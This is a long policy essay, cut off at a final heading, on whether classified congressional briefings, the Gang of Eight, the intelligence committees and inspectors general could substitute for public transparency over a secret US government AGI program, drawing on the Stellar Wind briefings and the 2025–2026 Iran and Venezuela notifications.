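# Classified Congressional Briefings and Inspectors General as Substitutes for Public Transparency

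## Who may see secret programs, and what public disclosure does

The United States government keeps the details of some programs, and sometimes their existence, from the public. Law and custom still require the executive branch to tell certain people outside those programs about them. These cleared overseers include eight leaders of Congress, the members of the intelligence and defense committees, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. They also include inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency head and Congress.

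The system of classified congressional briefings and inspectors general developed around espionage, covert action and weapons. The same officials would probably oversee any secret government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans can do. They might be the only outsiders who knew of it. Whether their knowledge could replace public knowledge depends a good deal on what they may read and what they may do afterward.

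### Classification, clearance and need to know

The agency that produces information classifies it according to the harm its release would do. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists three levels. Release of Confidential information would damage national security, release of Secret information would damage it seriously, and release of Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage".

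A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with information up to a given level. The holder must also have a "need to know" the particular item, usually because a job requires it. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes two further systems of restrictions on top of the three levels. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) comes from especially delicate intelligence sources and methods and requires separate approval. A special access program has its own list of named people who are allowed access, and its controls are stricter than those of its classification level. A person with a Top Secret clearance may be barred from seeing much Top Secret material.

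Members of Congress have access to classified information because of the office they hold, without a security clearance or background investigation. An Air Force instruction published by the Federation of American Scientists treats this access as automatic on election. Critics have long wanted ordinary vetting for elected officials. According to ClearanceJobs (2016), opponents answer that background investigations would compromise legislators' independence. This is a serious concern, since the executive branch would be choosing who could oversee it. House members instead swear an oath of secrecy once in each two-year Congress, while the Senate does not require one.

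Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides whether a person with access by virtue of office has a need to know. POGO notes that congressional rules leave that judgment to the congressional office concerned, while the executive branch maintains that it belongs to the agency where the information originated. The agency has the practical advantage because it holds the documents.

Staff do need clearances, and Congress limits them. Each House member may have two cleared personal aides, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that neither may hold SCI access. Senators also get two, plus a third if they sit on certain committees, such as Armed Services. In April 2019, by POGO's count, 284 Senate staff had Top Secret clearances with SCI access, and only 37 senators had an aide who could read SCI. By comparison, about 1.19 million people in the executive branch had Top Secret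 access in 2017. These figures are old, but they help explain why aides complain. "How am I supposed to advise my boss on what to do?" a senior congressional aide asked in NOTUS's *'We Don't Have the Full Picture'*, about a fight in Congress over renewing the foreign surveillance law. Committees have better-cleared staff, but a House member outside those committees who learned of a classified AI program might have to make sense of it without a personal aide who could read the file.

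### What a secure reading room allows

The most sensitive papers stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which Just Security describes as usually a room but sometimes a whole building, built for storing and reading such material. Phones stay outside because an adversary could turn one into a listening device. When House Republicans carried phones into a SCIF during the 2019 impeachment inquiry, the intelligence committee had to sweep the room. Members usually read classified papers in the Capitol basement, Local 10 (2022) reported, and staff may use a locked pouch to move documents even 30 feet.

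Under the House Intelligence Committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for the 2025–2026 Congress, a House member from outside the committee must request access to its classified material in writing and give specific reasons. The committee consults the Director of National Intelligence, considers how likely the member is to disclose the material, and takes a recorded vote. It may refuse the request or provide the information in another form. Even if it grants the request, it must take all necessary steps to leave out information about special access programs. The executive branch can also ask in writing for tighter limits, including on the committee's own members, and the chair may agree.

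A visiting lawmaker who is granted access can read the material, but any notes become committee property and must stay with the committee. The committee's security director records what the lawmaker saw. The lawmaker cannot ask an uncleared specialist to assess the material or explain it to constituents. The committee's own members must keep it secret for life, though they may discuss it with certain other cleared people in Congress.

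A 2026 dispute over Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, illustrates how this works. In a June letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote that the secret court overseeing this surveillance had found serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman had asked the administration to publish the court's opinion by May 15, but it refused. So Wyden put the details in a classified letter at the Senate's security office and urged senators to read it before they voted. Senators who read it could change their votes because of it but could not tell voters why. Two months earlier, Wyden had left another letter with House security about a secret legal interpretation on which several administrations had relied.

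### The case for informing a few people instead of everyone

A document published for American voters also informs foreign intelligence services, and nobody can take it back. Some facts lose their value once an adversary has them, and disclosing others can get people killed. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) cites both dangers in explaining why covert and clandestine operations are so sensitive. An AGI program would also have secrets to protect, starting with the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival who stole or downloaded them could run the model without paying to train it. The program would also need to protect its training methods and keep secret any gaps in a data center's defenses.

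When the public cannot examine a secret program, others can examine it on the public's behalf. Voters elect legislators and can remove them, and inspectors general and GAO auditors do not work for the program's managers. These overseers can see details that no government would publish, so in one respect they can know more than a well-informed public could. They also have powers that ordinary citizens lack. Congress can cut off funding or change the law, and its committees can compel testimony. The public even consents to the arrangement, in a sense, because the main statutes that establish it are public. On this view, publication is only a means to accountability, and where it would do too much harm, a better-informed and more powerful proxy can take its place.

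This is a strong argument, and critics of government secrecy accept part of it. In *Secret Law*, Manes (2018) grants that counterterrorism, military and intelligence operations often need secrecy to work, but objects to secret rules. Manes observes that few people mind when a judge seals a particular search warrant, but that a secret law of searches would be intolerable. Manes grades secret rules by how much they affect outsiders, how novel they are, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy lasts and how deep it goes. Outsiders know that a shallow secret is being kept from them, but do not suspect that a deep one exists. In the case of AGI, keeping model weights and security plans secret would be like sealing a warrant, while the rules on who may use the system, and against whom, look much more like the law of searches.

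The fear of leaks that justifies relying on overseers can also justify telling them less. If wider knowledge means more leaks, then telling Congress is risky too. In June 2025, during a dispute over the Trump administration's limits on sharing intelligence with Congress, the House intelligence chairman, Rick Crawford, told Axios he was "furious" at colleagues' handling of classified information (*Leaks are a problem*, 2025).

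### Five jobs that publication does

Public disclosure serves at least five purposes: it helps people detect wrongdoing, brings in outside expertise, lets voters and courts act, deters misconduct, and lets the public judge the overseers. Oversight by people with security clearances might serve one of these purposes well and another not at all, so "transparency" is too broad a standard for judging whether it is an adequate substitute.

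The most familiar function of public disclosure is detecting wrongdoing. When many people can read about a program, someone may recognize a lie or a broken law that insiders missed or tolerated. Congress's own system of secret briefings exists because of such detection. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislators became interested in formal notice of intelligence activities in the 1970s, after the press disclosed past abuses. The executive branch's classification rules also leave room for disclosures that expose wrongdoing. The Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) gives evidence of war crimes as one example of intelligence that Congress may want released because the public interest outweighs the case for secrecy.

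Publication also reaches people whom officials did not think to consult. For its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took testimony from 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings and put the transcripts online. It also received classified briefings and kept a classified annex for what it could not publish. Anyone can check the public part and write in to say that a witness was wrong. This matters more than usual for AI because much of the expertise is in companies and universities, among people without clearances who may notice a flaw in a safety test that a senator would miss.

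Voters and courts can act only on what they know. Manes recounts that after 2003 the government ran a No-Fly List but kept secret the basic rules for adding or removing a name, so a traveler barred from flying could not find out what standard to contest. During the Section 702 debate, Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reported that the public did not know the full scope of the law Congress was considering. People can still write to their representatives about such a law, but they can address only the parts they know about.

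Deterrence works earlier, by discouraging misconduct among officials who expect their decisions to become public. It is probably the hardest of the five to measure, because misconduct that never happened leaves no record. Exposure can also discourage honesty. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a member of the House intelligence committee, told Axios that briefers are often afraid to testify honestly because they do not trust Congress to keep quiet. Cleared overseers can also deter misconduct if officials believe the overseers will investigate thoroughly and can punish what they find.

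Finally, public disclosure lets people judge the overseers. The House Intelligence Committee forbids its members to reveal the substance of a closed session, including other members' questions, even when it is unclassified. The committee does post recorded votes on its bills and other business, so constituents can learn how their representative voted, but not whether the representative asked any hard questions in a briefing. A second secret overseer to watch the first would not help, because the public would know no more about the second.

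### What a secret AGI effort could look like

The idea of a national AGI program reached official Washington in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in the Commission's report, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. Neither measure requires secrecy, despite the comparison with the atomic bomb project, and neither provides for oversight.

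Congress has passed no public law creating such a program, but it has mandated a committee to study the subject. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a Senate bill for an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon on July 31, 2025, and by December a version had reached the annual defense bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The final law calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its senior defense officials are to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress and plan for systems such as AGI, according to Lawfare. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists deadlines of April 1, 2026, for setting up the committee and January 31, 2027, for its report to Congress.

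In November 2025 the administration applied the comparison to something else, the Genesis Mission, a publicly announced Energy Department platform for using AI in science. It called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) pointed out that the order could not supply new money by itself, but in July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Commission urged a sweeping initiative on quantum technology and AI in its next annual report, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

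The public record shows a proposal, a study committee and an open science program. A secret AGI effort, meaning one that the government runs or directs while hiding its existence, progress or rules from the public, could still take several forms. The simplest is a government laboratory, like wartime Los Alamos. An agency would own the computers and manage the researchers, and overseers would at least know which agency to ask for accounts and files.

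A company could instead do the work under a classified contract, which is closer to what the Commission had in mind. "It has to be contract vehicles with AI companies," commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025), adding that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The company would then hold most of the expertise and many of the records. An inspector general could read all of the agency's files and still know less than the contractor's engineers, unless the contract gave the government a right to look beyond those files.

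A company might also build AGI with its own money while officials reviewed its unreleased models in secret. The closest existing case is the classified federal review of frontier models (the most capable of their time) that began in June 2026. Although review alone does not make a company's work a government program, the work would come close to being one if officials used the review to steer what the company built, or who could use it, under rules the public could not read. Cleared overseers might then have no clear right to question the company, even though they had every right to question the reviewers.

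## Notifying eight congressional leaders

The Gang of Eight is the smallest group of cleared overseers in Congress. It exists because of covert action, which is government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. If a president thinks telling both intelligence committees about a covert action is too dangerous, he or she may tell only the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, the two Senate party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In February 2026, according to The Center Square, the eight were Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, John Thune, Chuck Schumer, Rick Crawford, Jim Himes, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, four from each party. This arrangement is probably the best candidate for combining near-total secrecy with a real outside check.

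### From the finding to the notice

The rules are in section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Before an agency may carry out a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must be in writing. In an emergency, the president may decide first, as long as the decision is recorded at the time and the written finding is completed within 48 hours.

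A finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also say whether the president expects to use third parties outside the government's control. It cannot approve an action that has already happened or one that would violate the Constitution or a statute. The next section of the code bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until a finding exists.

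Normally the president then reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. From then on, agency heads must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must hand over material the committees request, including the legal basis for the action. The committees must also receive written notice of significant later changes. In judging what is significant, the president must consider factors such as the risk of loss of life, the money involved and the diplomatic damage exposure might do. However, the agencies' duty to inform applies only so far as it is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

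The president may instead notify only the eight leaders if limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The statute does not define those circumstances. In a Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, Cumming (2006) concluded that the president appears to have sole discretion to decide when they exist. The president is still supposed to notify the eight before the action begins, and the chair of each intelligence committee must receive a signed copy of the finding.

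If a president tells nobody in advance, the law requires a full report to both committees "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* pointed out in 2013 that a president who skips the eight leaders beforehand apparently loses the option of telling only them afterward. The two branches have never agreed on what "timely" means, which weakens this restriction. In 1991 congressional negotiators took it to mean within a few days. President George H.W. Bush wrote that he expected to give notice that quickly, but he reserved a constitutional power to wait longer.

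### Why Congress settled on eight

Congress created the exception in 1980, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter had told neither intelligence committee in advance for fear of a leak, and the CIA director briefed them only afterward. Most members reportedly understood, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, worried that the silence reflected distrust. He suggested that future presidents tell a smaller number "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Notifying eight leaders was therefore meant as a remedy, and it was an improvement compared with telling no one.

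The arrangement has delivered less than its sponsors expected. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the eight leaders would decide when to bring in the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. More than three decades later, the Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. Any existing practices seemed to have come from the executive branch.

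In 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, Congress tried to clarify when the exception should apply. The Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the profits to Nicaraguan rebels. Congressional negotiators wrote that eight-person notice was for actions of "such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They expected the executive branch to tell an equally small number of its own people. But they put this in an explanatory statement and left the test in the statute as broad as before.

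### The changes of 2010

The most serious attempt to take the decision about restricted briefings away from the president came in 2009, the year of a public quarrel over what the CIA had told congressional leaders about its interrogation program. The House intelligence committee voted to repeal the Gang of Eight provision and let each intelligence committee write its own procedures for such briefings. On July 8 the Obama White House objected and warned that the president's senior advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee's version kept the provision but tightened its rules, and the House eventually accepted it.

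Since that law took effect in October 2010, a president who limits notice to the eight leaders must give them written reasons. The president must also tell all the other members of the intelligence committees that a finding exists and that only the eight have received it, give them a general description of it, and keep a record of which members received the finding and when.

This description turns a deep secret into a shallow one for an ordinary committee member, who at least knows that there is something to ask about. It may not help much, though, since the president need only make it as informative as the reasons for secrecy allow.

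Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to both committees or explain why access should stay restricted. Under the U.S. Code, this explanation goes only to the eight leaders, although the Congressional Research Service described it as going to all committee members. The same clause then starts another 180-day period, so a president can keep renewing the restriction for as long as the stated reasons last, without the approval of any court or committee.

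### The Gang of Four

The executive branch often tells only the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees about other sensitive intelligence work, mostly the collection of information. This group, known as the Gang of Four, has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. The Congressional Research Service traced similar notifications to the years before the intelligence committees existed, when officials gave a few committee leaders oral and often cursory briefings, sometimes with one or two senior aides present. A 2018 report from the service describes the modern notifications as having no "written record or notetaking".

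Committee leaders have reportedly accepted the practice as a way to reduce leaks. However, the 2010 protections apply only to findings, and an intelligence-gathering program that is not a covert action has no finding. The president therefore does not have to give written reasons for limiting the briefing to four people, and the other committee members have no right to a general description or to a review after 180 days. The executive branch also briefs all eight leaders in the same informal way on some especially sensitive activities other than covert action.

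### No notes, no lawyers and no vote

In January 2006 Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, complained to President George W. Bush about the restrictions on her and the other leaders who received these briefings. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Harman wrote that participants "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. They have to rely on memory, whereas a lawmaker in the House committee's reading room can reread a document.

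Little of this comes from the statute. Cumming found no legal provision governing whether or how committee leaders share what they hear with their members. At the time, both committees' rules gave every member access to all papers the committee received. Briefers may prefer oral briefings partly because they leave no papers. The restrictions seem to have rested on the executive branch's instructions and the leaders' willingness to follow them. A leader who refused might well have expected to be told less the next time.

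The eight do not vote on a covert action and cannot veto it. In 1980, Senator Howard Baker secured a provision that Congress's approval is not a condition for starting one. But the eight can object. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House committee, criticized colleagues who said they were powerless: "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything.'" He said that complaining to President Bush had changed a policy at least once.

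A covert action usually starts with money from a CIA reserve that Congress refills each year. The eight leaders could also try to persuade the two committees not to refill it, but they would have to either tell the committees about the action or ask them to cut the reserve without a proper explanation. Defenders of the system count this as a real power, and formally it is, though using it depends on telling more people than the briefing was meant to include.

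### Stellar Wind

The fullest public record of how these briefings work in practice concerns Stellar Wind, the code name for a surveillance program that President Bush authorized in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted international communications without a court order when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required court approval for such surveillance inside the United States. The program also included other activities, whose details were still classified when the inspectors general of five agencies issued their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

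White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, gave the first congressional briefing on October 25, 2001. They briefed the Gang of Four, which consisted of Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee; Porter Goss, the committee's chairman; and their Senate counterparts, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. The other four congressional leaders did not attend. Two weeks before the briefing, Pelosi had written to the NSA with concerns about the president's authority to conduct wiretaps.

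By the NSA's count, its directors gave members of Congress and their staff about 49 briefings between that day and January 17, 2007. Only 17 came before December 2005, when The New York Times revealed the program. A declassified list, reported in USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006), shows that 31 members had attended at least one of 30 briefings by May 2006. Half of those briefings took place in the five months after the disclosure. The full intelligence committees got their first briefing on May 17, the day before Hayden's confirmation hearing to lead the CIA. "It's a shame that it took an endangered nomination to make this happen," Harman said in Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director*.

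It is unclear whether the law allowed such limited notice. Eight-person notice is an exception for covert action, and Cumming judged that the NSA program looked more like intelligence collection, which the president must report to the full committees. Limiting notice to a few leaders therefore appeared "inconsistent with the law". The executive branch could respond that it had a duty to protect sources and methods, and that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings before. But Cumming noted that when Congress acknowledged this need for secrecy, it referred to withholding sensitive aspects of a program and did not recognize any right to conceal the program's existence.

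The fear of leaks also seems less persuasive given how many people already knew about the program. More than 500 people had been cleared for it by June 2002, according to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, quoted by the digital rights group EFF. Adding the few dozen members of two committees would have raised the risk only slightly.

#### A letter from someone who could not ask a lawyer

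Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. On July 17 he attended a briefing with both Hayden and the director of central intelligence, along with the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and their House counterparts, according to Media Matters (2006). The same day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities".

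Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the program had become public. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Roberts replied that he did not recall Rockefeller objecting at their many joint briefings, and that he remembered him voicing support to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. Both accounts could be true, because a senator may support a program's aim and still be unable to tell whether the program is legal.

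The legal problem was fairly easy to spot. The 1978 act allowed surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggested that Congress had meant to limit warrantless surveillance even in wartime. John Yoo, the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel with access to the program until May 2003, left that provision out of his opinions supporting the program. Two lawyers who reviewed his work later that year noticed the omission. In the week after the newspaper story, David Cole, a Georgetown law professor, raised the same 15-day limit in CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*. Rockefeller had sensed that something was wrong in July 2003, but he was not free to ask someone like Cole about it.

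Other leaders remembered hearing little. Graham told CBS News that the briefing he recalled "seemed fairly mechanical" and did not mention spying on individuals in the United States. Tom Daschle and Harry Reid, successive Senate Democratic leaders, both said that officials had withheld important details. Hayden disagrees, saying in HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs* that he had made a point in every briefing of conveying how large the program was: "They've got to know this is bigger than a bread box." Without the members' own notes, it is hard to say who is right.

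#### The meeting of March 10, 2004

By early 2004 the Justice Department's new lawyers had concluded that the law did not support some of the program's activities. The attorney general was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the program's renewal. On March 10, the day before the authorization was due to expire, Cheney and other officials called all eight congressional leaders to the White House Situation Room to tell them about the impasse. They did not invite anyone from the Justice Department, so the eight could not question the lawyers who had raised the objections.

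The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, told investigators that individual leaders had voiced concerns but that the consensus was to continue. When he said the same in testimony in 2007, Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle denied that there had been any consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. The Justice Department's inspector general did not try to interview the congressional leaders because the office considered this beyond the scope of the review. Gonzales's own notes were the only written record of the meeting that the Offices of Inspector General cited.

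Bush renewed the program the next morning on Gonzales's certification. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted letters of resignation, and several other officials considered leaving. On March 17 Bush modified some activities and ended others that the Justice Department thought legally unsupported. The pressure for these changes came from officials who had read the legal opinions and were ready to resign over them. Some congressional leaders had been attending briefings for more than two years by then.

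The executive's best reply came from Hayden, who told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress ever suggested in all those briefings that the NSA should stop. This deserves some weight, because several of the leaders probably did think the program worthwhile, and an overseer who approves of a program has not necessarily failed. But Rockefeller complained that he could not judge the program, and someone in that position may not feel able to demand an end to it either. Senator Evan Bayh described the difficulty after his first NSA briefing in May 2006, saying, "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know."

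### Iran and Venezuela, 2025–2026

More recent notifications have concerned military operations, which come under different rules. The covert action statute excludes traditional military activities, and the Congressional Research Service notes that advance notice is not typical for sensitive Defense Department activities that support a larger operation. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress before engaging in military action. Jacobson (2026) wrote for PolitiFact that telling the eight leaders beforehand is a longstanding practice, but events of the last two years have tested it.

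Before American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, the administration notified Johnson and Thune, the Republican leaders of the House and Senate. Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, got a call a little less than an hour before the strikes began, but the caller did not name the country (Ferris and Rimmer, *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, CNN). Officials tried several times to reach Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, but got through only after the strikes. Warner and Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also heard afterward, although their Republican counterparts were told in advance, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025). The White House said it had made bipartisan courtesy calls. Three days after the strikes, Jeffries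 complained in *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration Canceling Congressional Briefing on Iran* (2025) that the Gang of Eight had still not received a classified briefing.

None of the eight leaders, Republican or Democratic, was briefed before the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, according to multiple sources cited in ABC News' *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials could not announce the operation to Congress beforehand because it was a "trigger-based mission" that depended on conditions being right on a particular night, The Washington Times (2026) reported. President Trump said that "Congress has a tendency to leak," according to Michigan Public (2026).

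Rubio's point about timing has some merit. But Scripps News noted that the Obama administration had briefed the eight on events leading up to the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. That mission was hardly less delicate. Asking questions did not help lawmakers much. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had asked Rubio directly whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and Rubio had said no.

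Eight weeks later the administration did follow the custom. Rubio briefed the eight for an hour on the Tuesday before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, then telephoned them on Friday night and reached seven. The administration notified the armed services committees after the strikes had begun, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026). Schumer left the Tuesday briefing urging the administration to "make its case" to the nation, but he could not use what he had just heard to make a public case himself.

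The public learned of these operations within hours or days, whereas a research program might stay secret from everyone but the eight leaders for years. The operations still show how far an informal practice depends on a president's wishes. Over eight months, the same administration gave one party better notice than the other, then told no one in advance, then briefed nearly everyone it was supposed to. For a covert action, the statute at least names all eight offices, four of which are ordinarily held by the minority party in their chamber, so the president cannot comply by notifying only allies.

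### Why AGI research would probably fall outside the statute

All the formal protections described here apply only to covert actions, and research to build AGI probably would not count as one. Under the U.S. Code, a covert action is one in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad and intends to hide its role. A laboratory in New Mexico or a classified contract with an AI company could easily meet the secrecy condition, but training a model is not in itself an attempt to influence anything abroad.

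A lawyer might answer that the whole purpose of winning a race to AGI is to change the military balance with China. But this reading would make every secret weapon a covert action, including new bombers and warheads, and Congress has separate reporting rules for secret military technology. The definition also excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, so an agency that built AGI mainly to analyze intercepted messages could cite that exclusion.

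If the government secretly used such a system to sabotage a Chinese data center or sway an election in another country, however, that would fit the definition, and the president would need a finding. If agencies developed the technology under an existing finding, the president would have to consider whether the work needed expanded authorities "relating to research, development, or operations", one of the tests for reporting a significant new undertaking. The eight leaders might then learn of the system through the operation it served. By then the system would already exist, and the decisions about who controlled it and how it had been tested might be years old.

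A president could still choose to brief the eight about AGI research, as the Bush administration briefed congressional leaders on Stellar Wind. But without a finding, section 3093 would not require written reasons for leaving out the other committee members or notice to them that a restricted briefing had taken place, and it would not trigger the 180-day review. If an intelligence agency ran the research as an intelligence activity, the president would have the broader duty of keeping both committees fully and currently informed.

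## What the full intelligence committees can learn and do

The agencies must keep every member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence "fully and currently informed," a much broader duty than notifying eight leaders. It covers intelligence collection as well as covert action. Members can also call on cleared lawyers and investigators, demand documents and write the law that authorizes the agencies' spending, so they are probably better placed than any other group in Congress to check a secret program on the public's behalf.

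### The duty to inform

Senators worked out the duty to inform in 1976, when they created their committee through Senate Resolution 400. According to a Congressional Research Service history of the resolution, an early draft extended the duty to "significant anticipated activities". Congress later put the duty into statute. The president must also promptly report illegal intelligence activity, and the statute gives agencies no authority to withhold information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure.

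The executive branch claims that the Constitution lets it decide what Congress may see. In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the CIA that the president must have "ultimate and unimpeded authority" over who receives national security information, including members of Congress. Fisher (2008), in *Congressional Access to National Security Information*, replied that statutes create the agencies and set most of their duties. Fisher cites Attorney General Caleb Cushing, who advised department heads in 1854 that Congress could at any time ask them about official business. Fisher's argument seems stronger, since Congress can hardly fund and regulate agencies it cannot question.

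The duty applies only to intelligence activities, so it might not cover an AGI laboratory that the Energy Department ran as a science program or the Pentagon ran as weapons research.

### Budgets, subpoenas and staff

Each year the two committees write a bill authorizing the intelligence agencies' activities. The public can read the bill but not the amounts, which are in a classified schedule. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), this schedule has the legal status of public law. It is in a classified annex that goes to the president and the appropriations committees, and any senator may review it under the committee's rules. Most members from outside the committee would therefore have to visit a secure room to read the full law they are voting on.

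By statute, agencies may spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorized it. In practice, the appropriations committees provide the money and can include language that counts as authorization. Congress enacted no intelligence authorization bill for fiscal years 2006 through 2009, and the agencies kept operating. When no bill passes, the intelligence committees lose more than the agencies do, because the committees also use the bill to change the rules. In the bill for 2022, for example, Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to review and release information about the September 11 attacks, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

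The committees can also use their annual bill to give up powers. In May 2026 Senator Wyden called the Senate committee's bill for the next fiscal year "a dramatic retreat for congressional oversight". The bill would end Senate confirmation of the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). Confirmation hearings give senators a rare chance to question nominees who still need their votes.

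Both committees can issue subpoenas, but they have trouble enforcing them against the executive branch. A chamber that holds an official in contempt must usually ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department answers to the president. A federal law lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas, but generally not against executive officials acting in their official capacity. Committees therefore tend to bargain for documents, using the budget, nominations and the threat of embarrassment as leverage.

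The committees' clearest advantage over the eight leaders is their staff. The Congressional Research Service explains that a committee's chair decides which staff positions need clearances and must request each one. Staff of the Senate committee also agree under oath to follow Senate rules on secrecy. A few staff members with time and access can read far more than any senator could. But they cannot examine a program that the agency has shown only to the chair and vice chair.

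### Publishing a secret over the president's objection

Congress does not have to accept the president's judgment about what must stay secret. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 lets the Senate committee publish classified information it holds, and any member can force a vote on doing so within five days, according to the text quoted in Roll Call's *Wyden Ponders Release of CIA Torture Report Without White House Consent*.

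Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) sets out how the Senate intelligence committee can release classified information. The committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the information came from the executive branch and the executive wants it kept secret, the committee consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the president. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If the president does not object, the committee may publish the information.

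If the president objects, a majority of the committee or the two party leaders jointly may send the question to the full Senate. The Senate then meets in closed session on the fourth day and must finish by the end of the ninth. It votes in public, without debate and without revealing what the vote is about. It may approve publication, refuse it or leave the final decision to the committee.

The House procedure is similar. Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (2018) traces it to the House committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s under Otis Pike. That committee, whose own report leaked but was never officially released, proposed the wording for any permanent successor, and the House adopted it unchanged.

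For four decades neither chamber used these powers. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the Senate committee had never invoked Section 8, and a year later Point of Order found no sign of a full Senate vote under it. The first use came in January 2018, when the House intelligence committee's Republican majority voted to release a memo criticizing the FBI's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the same majority voted against releasing the Democrats' dissenting memo. President Trump did not object to the Republican memo, so the vote did not test what happens when a president refuses.

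The drafters expected few disagreements to reach the Senate floor, because the committee and the executive would normally settle them first. The power can influence these negotiations even when nobody uses it, and it may have done so in the fight over the CIA interrogation report. But the Senate has left the power unused since 1976, so a president has little reason to fear it.

#### What one member may say

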